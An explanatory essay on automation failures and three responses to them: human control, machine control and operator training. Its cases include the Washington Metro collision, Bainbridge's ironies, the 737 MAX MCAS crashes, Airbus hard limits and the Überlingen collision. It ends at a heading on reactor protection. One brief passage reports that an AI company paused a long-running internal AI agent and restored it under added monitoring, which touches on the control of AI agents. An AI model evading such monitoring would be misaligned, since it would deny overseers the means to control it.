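# Three responses to automation failures: human control, machine control, or training people to work with automation

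## How automation fails and who can take control

Automation is the use of machines for control, planning or decisions that people would otherwise handle. For example, an autopilot holds an aircraft on course, a signalling system keeps trains apart, and a driver-assistance system steers a car within its lane. Most such systems still have an *operator*, such as a pilot, driver or control-room technician, who controls or supervises the system while it runs. An *automation failure* is harm or near-harm caused when the automation malfunctions, when it works as designed but in an unsuitable situation, or when its operator misunderstands it. After a failure, designers have to decide what to change.

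There are three ways to respond to automation failures. *Human control* shifts authority from the machine to the operator, and *machine control* does the reverse. *Training* leaves authority where it is and teaches the operator to understand what the machine is doing and when to intervene.

Human control and machine control each have a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, designers remove either the automated function or the operator. In the weak form, they keep both and decide whose command prevails. Cruise control that switches off when the driver touches the brake pedal is a weak form of human control. Anti-lock brakes are a weak form of machine control, since they ease the brake pressure to prevent a skid however hard the driver presses. A lift without an attendant is an uncontroversial example of strong machine control. Designers can also apply the strong form to a single function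 and leave the operator in charge of the rest, as they do with airliner engines. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) consider digital engine control so reliable that pilots could not meaningfully improve safety by controlling the engine directly. Training has no strong form in this sense, because it requires both an operator and an automated function.

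The Washington Metro has switched between automatic and manual driving. Its trains had some automated features when the system opened 50 years ago (McMurray, 2026, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*). In June 2009 a train under automatic control hit a stopped train, and nine people died. Metro switched to manual driving shortly afterwards, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025). This was the strong form of human control, applied to one function. Automatic driving returned line by line between December 2024 and June 2025. According to the transit authority's announcement, WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (2025), operators stay in the cab to watch the track and close the doors, and automatic driving is not allowed in bad weather or when workers are on the tracks. Officials have since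 advanced a plan that could bring the strong form of machine control, with computers fully controlling trains, to the Red Line, where the 2009 collision happened. The plan is still years from completion.

### Authority and attention

*Final authority* is the power to have one's command take effect when operator and machine disagree. If a passenger holds down a lift's "close" button while somebody's foot is in the doorway, and the door opens anyway, the door sensor has final authority. An *override* cancels or replaces the other party's command, as when a driver brakes to disengage cruise control. Designers can split final authority between operator and machine. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the 2009 collision, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), describes a system in which a steady speed command of zero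 stops a train whether the operator or the computer is driving. The operator also has an emergency brake, so either party can stop the train whatever the other commands.

People may have formal authority over an automated system but little practical ability to control it. Some cars with driver assistance brake for obstacles that are not there, and van Paassen and colleagues point out that the driver has a duty to intervene but no quick way to override the braking.

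A *takeover* is the transfer of active control from the machine to the operator, often at short notice. For example, a driver has to take over when the lane-keeping system can no longer detect the lane markings, sounds a chime and stops steering.

The remaining terms describe what can go wrong in the operator's attention or understanding. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a sign that says the road is closed. *Complacency* is reduced checking of automation that has usually worked. For example, someone who has relied on a spellchecker for years may stop rereading letters before sending them. An aviation definition in MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021) starts instead from a state of mind, "self-satisfaction", which is harder to observe than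 checking. An operator who is *out of the loop* no longer has a current picture of the process because the machine has been running it. A driver who has followed satellite navigation through an unfamiliar city, for instance, may not know where he is when the screen goes dark.

*Mode confusion* is a mistaken belief about which operating mode the automation is in, and so about what it will do next. A concertgoer has it if he is sure his phone is on silent when it isn't. The problem is worse for pilots because autopilots have many modes and often switch between them automatically under complicated conditions, so a pilot can be wrong about the mode without having touched anything. Such beliefs depend on the operator's *mental model*, which is his working understanding of how the automation behaves and why. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, include in it the causal relationships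 between a system's components. Someone who turns an ordinary thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm the room faster has a faulty mental model, because the setting determines when the heating stops, not how fast the room warms.

Google ran into several of these problems at once in the autumn of 2012, when it lent self-driving cars to employees for the freeway part of their commute. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial (the project later became Waymo). The volunteers had signed a promise to pay attention all the time and knew they were on camera, but one still turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop. Engineers considered ways to keep drivers ready to take over, then chose the strong form of machine control, a car that needs no human intervention. The account gives no count of lapses and comes from a company explaining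 its own product, so it is better evidence of why Google made that choice than of how often drivers stop paying attention.

### Malfunction, misfit and misreading

In a *malfunction*, the machine does not do what its designers built it to do. The Metro collision began with a malfunction in a track circuit, a device that senses whether a train is on a stretch of rail. Faulty electronics in the circuit were producing a spurious signal that mimicked a valid one, so the system stopped detecting a train halted near Fort Totten station. The speed command for the train behind it had dropped to zero, but 39 seconds later the command returned to 55 miles an hour, and the trains collided within another minute.

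A person who can see a stopped train should be able to overrule a computer that has lost track of it, and this operator could. Investigators found her emergency brake button pressed in, which suggests that she saw the train and braked too late. Manual driving would not have fixed the fault, because manually driven trains relied on the same speed commands. Progressive Railroading's *WMATA returns use of ATC on all Metrorail lines* (2025) notes that automatic operation turned out not to have caused the crash. Metro had stopped using the function that drives the train and kept the one that had failed. A driver with her hands on the controls might have been warier of the 55 mph speed command, but this is conjecture.

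What counts as a malfunction depends on where one draws the boundaries of the system. Metro had developed a circuit test after two near-collisions in 2005, and the NTSB also blamed it for not using the test across its network. None of the technicians investigators interviewed was familiar with the test. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argues more generally that the concept of automation failure has limits once the boundaries of the system expand.

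In a *misfit*, the machine does what its designers intended, but in a situation they did not foresee. When a door plug failed on a Boeing 737 MAX, the loss of cabin pressure automatically opened the cockpit door, as designed, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. Van Paassen and colleagues attribute such cases to designers' reliance on imagined scenarios. These can cover nearly everything that happens in a lift shaft, but street traffic keeps producing situations that designers did not imagine.

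Misfits seem to call for training, because the machine is sound and useful most of the time and the operator needs to know when its design does not fit the situation. But nobody can teach a pilot about a side effect that the designers have not noticed. Van Paassen and colleagues want operators on hand to deal with whatever designers fail to foresee, which supports human control as much as training.

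In a *misreading*, the operator misunderstands what the machine is doing. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute to an older paper of that name, describes a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the navigation system. To silence the alarms that followed, they raised the limit on how sharply the system could steer. They then handed over to the second mate, who didn't know about the settings. As the ship's turns grew, he switched the system off and steered by hand, which made the swings worse. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

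Machine control would have kept the captain's settings in place. A designer may well favor it anyway, because the system was steering exactly as its settings required and the mistakes were all human. Strauch thinks the mate was right to switch the system off, and the investigators listed inadequate training among the contributing causes.

Some accidents fit all three descriptions. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite positioning signal, and the navigation system fell back on estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours the crew followed an electronic chart that showed the ship on course. They disregarded lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water, and the ship ran aground. The signal loss was a malfunction, the fallback was a designed feature that did not suit a day's sailing, and the crew's trust in the chart was a misreading.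 Lee and Seppelt suggest that the accident can be seen either as a technical fault in an otherwise good design or as a design that failed to counteract people's tendency to rely too much on automation that generally works. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) takes a view of aviation similar to the second. On that view, the main job of human-factors specialists is to specify how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, both when it has failed and when it "performs as designed" but trouble still follows. An investigator's recommendations will therefore depend on whether the investigation focuses on which part broke or on what the crew could see.

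### Bainbridge's ironies

Strauch was honouring an older paper, Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mostly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Strauch recalls that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, managers, designers and regulators had called for removing operators to remove human error. Bainbridge explained why this would not achieve what they hoped.

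Bainbridge began by arguing that designers who distrust operators and automate their work replace operators' errors with their own. She acknowledged that she had little data. People who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them because the figures were hard to interpret. She claimed only that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble, and did not settle whether they do more harm than the errors they replace.

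Automated systems still need an operator. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has thought much about. The main ones are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. Fine judgement of timing and force fades especially quickly, so someone who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. When the output swings, he may be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his own last action. Strauch sees the second mate's ship as almost exactly this case, though the mate's ignorance of the settings seems to have been at least as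 big a problem as any loss of skill.

Knowledge also fades without use, since people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Even a skilled operator needs time to build a current picture of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

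Monitoring automation is also hard for people. Citing vigilance studies published in 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Extra alarms also cause problems when several go off together, as happened to the crew of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

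Automation can also hide a developing failure by correcting for it until it no longer can. Strauch's example is a Boeing 747SP bound for San Francisco that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiral dive, and the pilots recovered seconds before it would have hit the sea. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor what they control for unusual movements, and to "fail obviously".

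Bainbridge called monitoring the computer's decisions "an impossible task". The plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

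Her remedies depend largely on how fast the failure develops and how much it costs to shut the plant down. She did not conclude that plants should return to manual control. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Where a failure develops in seconds without warning, as in a pressurised water reactor, she asked for a reliable automatic response whatever the investment. If engineers cannot supply one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

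Slower failures leave time for people to take control, provided they have practised. Bainbridge proposed that operators spend a short part of every shift on hands-on control, or practise on a simulator if managers found that idea laughable. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so instructors have to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Operators of automation that rarely needs help may need the greatest investment in training, because they get the least experience on the job.

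Her third remedy is human-computer collaboration, in which the operator still makes the decisions and the computer advises him, checks the effects of his actions or takes over some of the load. Because he stays in the loop, he is more likely to keep both his skill and his awareness of what the process is doing. This makes the remedy an early version of the weak form of human control. The experiments she cited had mixed results. In one, operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do. She took this to mean that computer help is most useful when the workload is high.

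An aircraft in flight does not fit neatly into this scheme. It cannot be shut down, so a person or a machine has to stabilise it, and Bainbridge did not class it with the reactor, which can fail too fast for any person to respond. She wrote that the choice between person and machine would depend on how fast the particular process changes, how often its automation fails and how good its operator is.

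## The case for leaving the final decision to people

Bainbridge left open who should stabilise an aircraft when its automation fails. Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, wanted the pilot to make the final decision on that and on everything else the aircraft does. He held this view even though *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) described human error as the dominant cause of aircraft accidents.

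Advocates of human control argue that designers cannot foresee every situation, that a person on the spot can notice when the assumptions built into the machine no longer hold, and that whoever is responsible for the outcome needs the power to affect it. If all three claims are true, the operator must be able to overrule the machine.

### From unforeseen failures to final authority

Billings supported the first premise with a list of mechanical failures. An engine on a United Airlines DC-10 failed catastrophically at Sioux City in 1989, a cargo door on a United 747 gave way the same year, and the fuselage of an Aloha Airlines 737 failed over Hawaii. Weather is only partly predictable, and a small procedural slip can have effects that somebody must deal with as they happen. Automation also fails in unpredictable ways, so adding more of it does not remove the unpredictability. Few people would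 dispute any of this, but it doesn't by itself favour people over machines, since pilots had not foreseen these failures either.

The second premise is meant to supply the difference. Billings argued that people can pick out signals in noise, reason under uncertainty and organise what they see into concepts. These abilities let them deal with failures that designers never imagined. He thought that computers could do this only in narrow, well-understood domains and might never match human flexibility. That part of the argument has held up least well, but the premise can be true without it. A pilot who has different evidence from the computer can catch its mistake without being cleverer than it is. If the computer depends on one faulty sensor, a pilot who looks out of the window or at a colleague's instruments may see what is wrong.

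People can notice such things, but they don't always do so. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* had the final decision and shot down an airliner. The strength of this argument for human control therefore depends on how often people overrule a machine that was right.

The third premise is partly about fairness. Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, recalls Billings applying it to air traffic controllers: "you cannot hold someone responsible for something over which they don't have full authority." US regulations already gave the pilot in command almost unlimited authority so that he could meet his responsibility for the flight, which Billings called "axiomatic in civil aviation". But one could also satisfy the premise by leaving the machine in charge and making its manufacturer responsible. The premise supports human control only as long as the law and the public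 continue to hold the pilot responsible.

Billings called his approach *human-centred automation*, meaning automation that works cooperatively with its human operators towards stated objectives. The definition excludes both a fully robotic aircraft, in which no person has a critical role, and a fully manual one, which has no automation to design. His proposal is therefore the weak form of human control.

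Billings argued that a pilot can command a flight only if he is involved in it, and that he can be involved only if he has information about it. Legal authority and an off switch are not enough. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, which has to behave predictably because otherwise he cannot tell a fault from a feature he has not met before. Billings wanted the automation to monitor the pilot too, since people also fail. He wanted the pilot to know what the automation was set to do, and the automation to have information about what the pilot intended.

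### Soft limits

Boeing adopted a similar principle for its flight decks and used it to sell them. In a news release about their value to airlines, Boeing (2000) said it believed that "pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane". The company added that technology should help pilots, not replace them. Frank Santoni, chief pilot for the 777, said he was convinced that giving pilots command of the aircraft's full capabilities improved safety, among other benefits. Because the release is a sales document, it is weak evidence for those benefits, though it is good evidence of what Boeing was promising.

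Soft limits are one way to keep that promise. A *soft limit* is a boundary that the machine warns about or resists, but that the operator can cross with deliberate effort. In some cars, the steering wheel tugs back towards the middle at the edge of the lane, and a driver who wants to leave the lane turns it harder. Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* contrasts Boeing's soft limits with Airbus's hard limits, which pilots cannot cross while the protection is working.

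The 737 has soft limits around the stall, which don't stop a pilot from continuing to pull the control column. An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep and the wings lose lift. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, describes two devices that guard against this. Before a stall develops, a motor with an off-centre weight shakes the column, which pilots can feel and hear. At high angles of attack, another device changes the force needed to move the column.

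A soft limit is useful because crossing it is sometimes the lesser evil. A pilot about to hit a mountain, for example, may reasonably risk a stall. The designer has to decide how strongly the control column should resist. If the column is too light, a distracted pilot may cross the limit without noticing, but if it is too heavy, the limit is effectively a hard one for a tired or weaker pilot.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

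Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software behind the two 737 MAX accidents, to provide resistance of this kind. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that near a stall and in hard manoeuvres, these engines make the control column feel lighter than the agency's rules allow.

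MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots *trim* an aircraft by tilting the stabiliser until the nose stays where they want it without pressure on the column. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder to keep raising it. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps (wing panels extended for take-off and landing) up, and only at angles of attack that airliners do not normally reach.

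The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to KNKT, MCAS ran on one of two flight control computers, which alternated between flights, and each computer read the sensor on its own side. A false high reading from the sensor in use therefore had the same effect as a real approach to a stall. At low speed, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, which takes just over nine seconds.

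Pilots could stop or reverse this with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but doing so also reset MCAS. If the sensor still read high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. KNKT traces this behaviour to an assumption that crews would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to neutral. The FAA notes that each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its position. A crew that corrected only part of each movement would end up with the nose trimmed further and further down.

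Pilots naturally pull back on the column when the nose falls. On all other 737s, this triggers a switch that cuts off any nose-down trim. MCAS had to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active, and pulling back no longer stopped the trim.

That left two cutout switches on the console between the pilots. Setting either one to CUTOUT removed power from the stabiliser motor, which stopped MCAS until the switch was moved back. But it also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

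Boeing had kept to its principle in the sense that pilots could always override MCAS. However, a pilot who did so with the trim switches had to repeat this every few seconds, and the lasting override helped only pilots who had worked out that the stabiliser was the problem.

### What Boeing assumed and what the crews did

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed in its hazard assessment that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the column, and follow memorised procedures to deal with the fault. On this basis, Boeing classed an unwanted activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models, not just the MAX.

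Boeing also had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but the test moved the stabiliser as MCAS would without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. A real sensor fault also shakes the control column and sets off warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree, so the accident crews had to pick out the stabiliser's movement from several other apparent problems. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how so many alerts could affect a crew's response.

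The first crew known to have met the problem survived it, on a Lion Air MAX flight from Denpasar to Jakarta in October 2018. An earlier repair had left the plane's left-hand sensor miscalibrated, so it read about 20 degrees too high. The column shook from take-off. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and decided his own were wrong. The first officer found the aircraft "too heavy to hold back". An off-duty pilot in the observer's seat warned that the plane was diving, and the captain moved the switches to cutout. When he moved them back, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the power again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

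This is close to what Billings had in mind. The pilots had never met this fault, but they compared the two sets of instruments and found a way around it. But they did not pass on what they had learned. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the shaking column, the runaway trim or the use of the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position after landing. Engineers in Jakarta worked on the faults he had listed and released the aircraft for its next flight with the bad sensor still installed.

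On 29 October another crew flew the aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. The control column began to shake as the nose lifted. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS inactive, but retracted them about two minutes later. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered nearly every activation with the trim switches while the first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read it.

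About a minute before the crash, the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer also used the trim switches, but more briefly. By the times in KNKT's record, he applied about ten seconds of nose-up trim in short bursts, against some 23 seconds of nose-down trim. His pull on the column rose from 65 to 93 pounds. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain answered that it was OK. KNKT's timeline includes no use of the cutout switches. All 189 people on board died.

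Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a revised procedure, which stressed that pilots should move the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, the left-hand sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right-hand one. The captain countered part of the first nose-down movement and all of the second. The crew then discussed the switches and, the flight data suggest, moved them to cutout but did not leave them there.

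By then the aircraft was out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling to hold it level. The cutout switches had stopped MCAS but also disabled the motor that could have reversed the trim MCAS had applied. About half a minute before impact, the recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, so the switches were probably no longer in cutout. MCAS activated five seconds later and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board. These details come from preliminary findings that the NTSB used in 2019. The FAA later had Boeing test the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand because of concerns about its role in the accidents. The agency accepted that the system met the rules up to maximum operating speed.

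### The redesign and its rival explanations

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and allowed it back into service in November 2020. MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The readings on the two accident aircraft differed by far more than that. A message alerting pilots to such a disagreement is now standard. Before, it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

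MCAS may also activate only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold. The pilots' trim switches pause it but no longer reset it, so when it resumes it can use only what remains of its original allowance. A separate limit prevents it from moving the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot control the nose with the column alone. Boeing's *737 Updates* describes this limit and says pilots can override MCAS at any time. They could before, too, but the aircraft no longer cancels their override after five seconds.

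These changes gave pilots more authority and also made the aircraft less dependent on them. The FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. During the review, the FAA and Boeing found another, extremely unlikely computer fault that would have needed a prompt response from the pilots. Boeing dealt with it by having the two flight control computers check each other's trim commands and shut down erroneous ones, a solution that someone who wanted to give machines more authority might also have chosen.

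Advocates of machine control can argue that the accidents support their view. On their reading, Boeing designed a function badly by letting one sensor trigger it, and comparing two sensors would have prevented both crashes without any help from the pilots. That account offers no reason to give people more authority, because pilots would not have needed to overrule a well-built machine.

Advocates of training point to the crew that landed, which had the same aircraft and the same fault as the crew of flight 610. The FAA inferred that an average crew with no prior awareness of the problem could sort it out using existing procedures. One flight is weak evidence for that, particularly since a third pilot was watching from behind. The FAA also required new training before US airline pilots could fly the aircraft again, and Boeing added or revised eight procedures. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman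 of the NTSB, put more of the blame on the assumptions made by Boeing and the FAA. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that he spoke of a gap between those assumptions and what pilots experienced with several alarms going off at once.

The investigation's findings are consistent with all these interpretations. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the investigation found nine contributing factors and treated Boeing as the catalyst. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) lists maintenance problems, pilot errors, and faults in design and certification.

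The best argument for human control from the accidents is that an override should be easy to find and should stay in effect. This is a narrower claim than "trust the pilot". If pulling the column had still stopped the trim, or if one press of the trim switch had kept MCAS off, the captain of flight 610 would not have had to counter MCAS more than 20 times. A second sensor protects against a sensor fault, and a new checklist protects against a fault that somebody has already diagnosed, but a lasting override might also help with a fault that nobody has thought of yet.

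### Removing the automation altogether

Deleting MCAS would have been the strong form of human control. The FAA did not require this because the aircraft would have broken the rules on how heavy the control column must feel, and Boeing had not proposed a comparable replacement. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's basic stall behaviour with and without MCAS to confirm that this behaviour met the rules either way. The main loss would have been the heavier column, and it is hard to say how many accidents that prevents.

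The main objection to removing automation is that the accidents it prevents are hard to count. Investigators examine an accident that a machine causes, but a flight on which the machine prevented one looks ordinary. People who count only the accidents that automation causes may therefore remove machines that were doing more good than harm.

Washington's Metro risked giving up such benefits when it drove its trains manually for more than 15 years after the 2009 collision. Passengers gained from this only if the failures that manual driving avoided outweighed the mistakes it allowed, such as overshooting a platform or passing a red signal. The track-circuit fault behind the collision does not count as an avoided failure, because manual driving left it in place.

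In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described a similar reversal. It had stopped internal use of a long-running AI agent, a program that works through a task over many steps, and later brought the agent back with added monitoring.

There is better evidence of what people would lose by giving up ground-proximity warnings, which alert pilots that they are about to fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Billings reported that such accidents declined sharply after airliners began to carry the devices in 1975. There was also some evidence that near misses had replaced crashes, as one would expect if the warnings worked. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out every other cause, but the warnings are a plausible one because they target this specific type of accident.

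Billings did not see this as an argument against human authority, because the device only warned the pilot, who still decided what to do and flew the manoeuvre. Advocates of the weak form can therefore answer that keeping the sensors and alarms lets them leave the final decision to a person without giving up the machines' help in preventing accidents.

Billings acknowledged two weaknesses in this answer. Pilots may come to rely on a warning as their first check when its designers intended it as a backup, and the warning may fail. He cited a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas, whose crews apparently did not check that they had set up the aircraft correctly for take-off. In both cases, the automatic warning that should have caught the omission did not work.

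Warnings are also useful only if a person has time to act on them. Billings wanted designers to simplify a pilot's tasks before automating them. But he accepted that a machine would have to do tasks that designers could not simplify or that were too urgent for a person to perform effectively.

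## The case for leaving the final decision to the machine

The case for machine control begins with the tasks that Billings thought too urgent for a person. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor, watching from another jet, shouted at him over the radio to recover. At the third shout, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

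This pilot was unconscious, so he couldn't have used an override. But advocates of machine control also worry about operators who are awake. People under stress make errors that designers can predict, because earlier operators made the same ones. If operators can cancel the machine's response, some will do so when they shouldn't. Other things being equal, a larger share of overrides will be mistakes when the machine is more reliable, because there are fewer machine errors to correct.

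The argument that the machine's command should prevail applies only to well-specified emergencies, in which designers can define the danger in advance, detect it reliably and name a response that is nearly always right. For example, an aircraft about to hit the ground should almost always pull up. The argument does not extend to choosing where to land with a sick passenger and a storm ahead, because the right answer depends on details that no designer can list.

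This is the weak form of machine control, because the operator stays in charge the rest of the time. Hobbs and colleagues call this arrangement *run time assurance*. A monitor checks what the operator's commands would do, and a backup controller changes or replaces only those that would lead to danger.

The designer has to decide when the backup should step in. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car is already unsafe, because no amount of braking will stop it in time. If its speed is *v*, its hardest braking is *a* and the distance to the wall is *d*, the car can stop only if *v*²/2*a* is no greater than *d*. A machine that reacts almost instantly can wait until the two are nearly equal. A driver who needs *t* seconds to react travels a further *vt* before he brakes, so he has to start that much earlier. Once the car is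 inside that extra distance, only the machine can still prevent the crash. The student pilot was losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so he would have fallen about that far for each second he took to react.

### Airbus's hard limits

Airbus applied this idea in the A320, the first airliner with full *flight-envelope protection*. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and forces within which it can fly safely. In an Airbus, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. When everything is working, the computers follow a set of rules called *normal law*, under which they do not carry out any part of a command that would take the aircraft outside its envelope.

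For example, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the steepest angle of attack the computers allow, which is just short of a stall. If he pushes the stick fully to one side, the aircraft banks to 67 degrees and no further. With the flaps up, the computers limit the load on the airframe to 2.5 times the force of gravity, and they raise the nose if the aircraft is flying too fast.

Airbus does not see hard limits as taking control away from pilots. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reprints an FAA summary of the company's design principles, including that automation must not lead the aircraft out of the safe envelope and that the pilot should be able to use the whole of that envelope in extraordinary circumstances. Airbus has argued that hard limits make this possible, because a pilot who has to dodge another aircraft can immediately move the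 stick as far as it will go. Without the protection, the pilot would have to feel for the limit, and very few airline pilots have experienced 2.5 g in flight.

US Airways flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson River in January 2009 after losing both engines, offers some support for Airbus's argument. The NTSB found that the low-speed protection was active during the last 150 feet of the descent and let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. But the same software also kept the aircraft from reaching the steepest angle that normal law permits. A good pilot might also have managed the landing in an aircraft without hard limits, so the case illustrates the argument but does not prove it.

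The protections depend on sensor data. If the computers lose reliable airspeed or angle-of-attack readings, they switch to *alternate law*, in which some limits remain but the stall protection weakens or disappears. After further failures they switch to *direct law*, in which the control surfaces follow the stick. These switches are sensible because a limit based on false data may be worse than no limit, but they return authority to the pilots when the instruments are unreliable and alarms are probably sounding. The crew of Air France 447 stalled their aircraft after its computers switched to alternate law.

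A crew can also cause the switch deliberately by turning off some of the units that supply the data. Pilots can therefore get around even a hard limit, though they would be unlikely to work out how in a hurry.

### Collision avoidance and Überlingen

Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) explains that it monitors the surrounding airspace without any equipment on the ground, warns the pilot and recommends a manoeuvre. When two equipped aircraft are on course to collide, their systems coordinate by radio and issue instructions, called *resolution advisories*, for one crew to climb and the other to descend. The machine makes the decision, and the pilot normally carries it out.

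On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Russia and a DHL cargo Boeing were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses above Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the advisory. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system was showing a climb, and another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. Both aircraft kept descending and collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

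TCAS had better information than the controller. The two aircraft were exchanging altitude data directly, while his radar picture updated every few seconds and his screen didn't show that TCAS had issued advisories. Still, his instruction to the Tupolev to descend would have taken it out of the way if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller, but each crew followed a different one. The case for giving TCAS priority therefore depends more on both crews knowing which instruction to obey than on the machine being right more often.

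The Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller. German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the crew's manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection against a collision. The year before, the crew of a Japan Airlines 747 over Japan had followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend while TCAS was advising a climb. They missed another of the airline's aircraft, but the violent last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Advocates of machine control have this sort of repeated error in mind.

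In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's flight path once its crew has reported an advisory.

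This rule gives the machine priority over the controller, but the pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre and can disobey. Pilots have five seconds to respond to an advisory, and half that if TCAS reverses it, according to AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*. It also says that nearly half of the pilots in one study responded weakly or incorrectly. The article doesn't identify the study, and it argues for a cockpit display that its author's organisation has been testing, so the figure is weak evidence. But if it is even roughly right, requiring pilots to obey TCAS is not enough, and the autopilot should also fly the manoeuvre, as it now can on some Airbus aircraft.

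### Reactor protection and Three Mile Island

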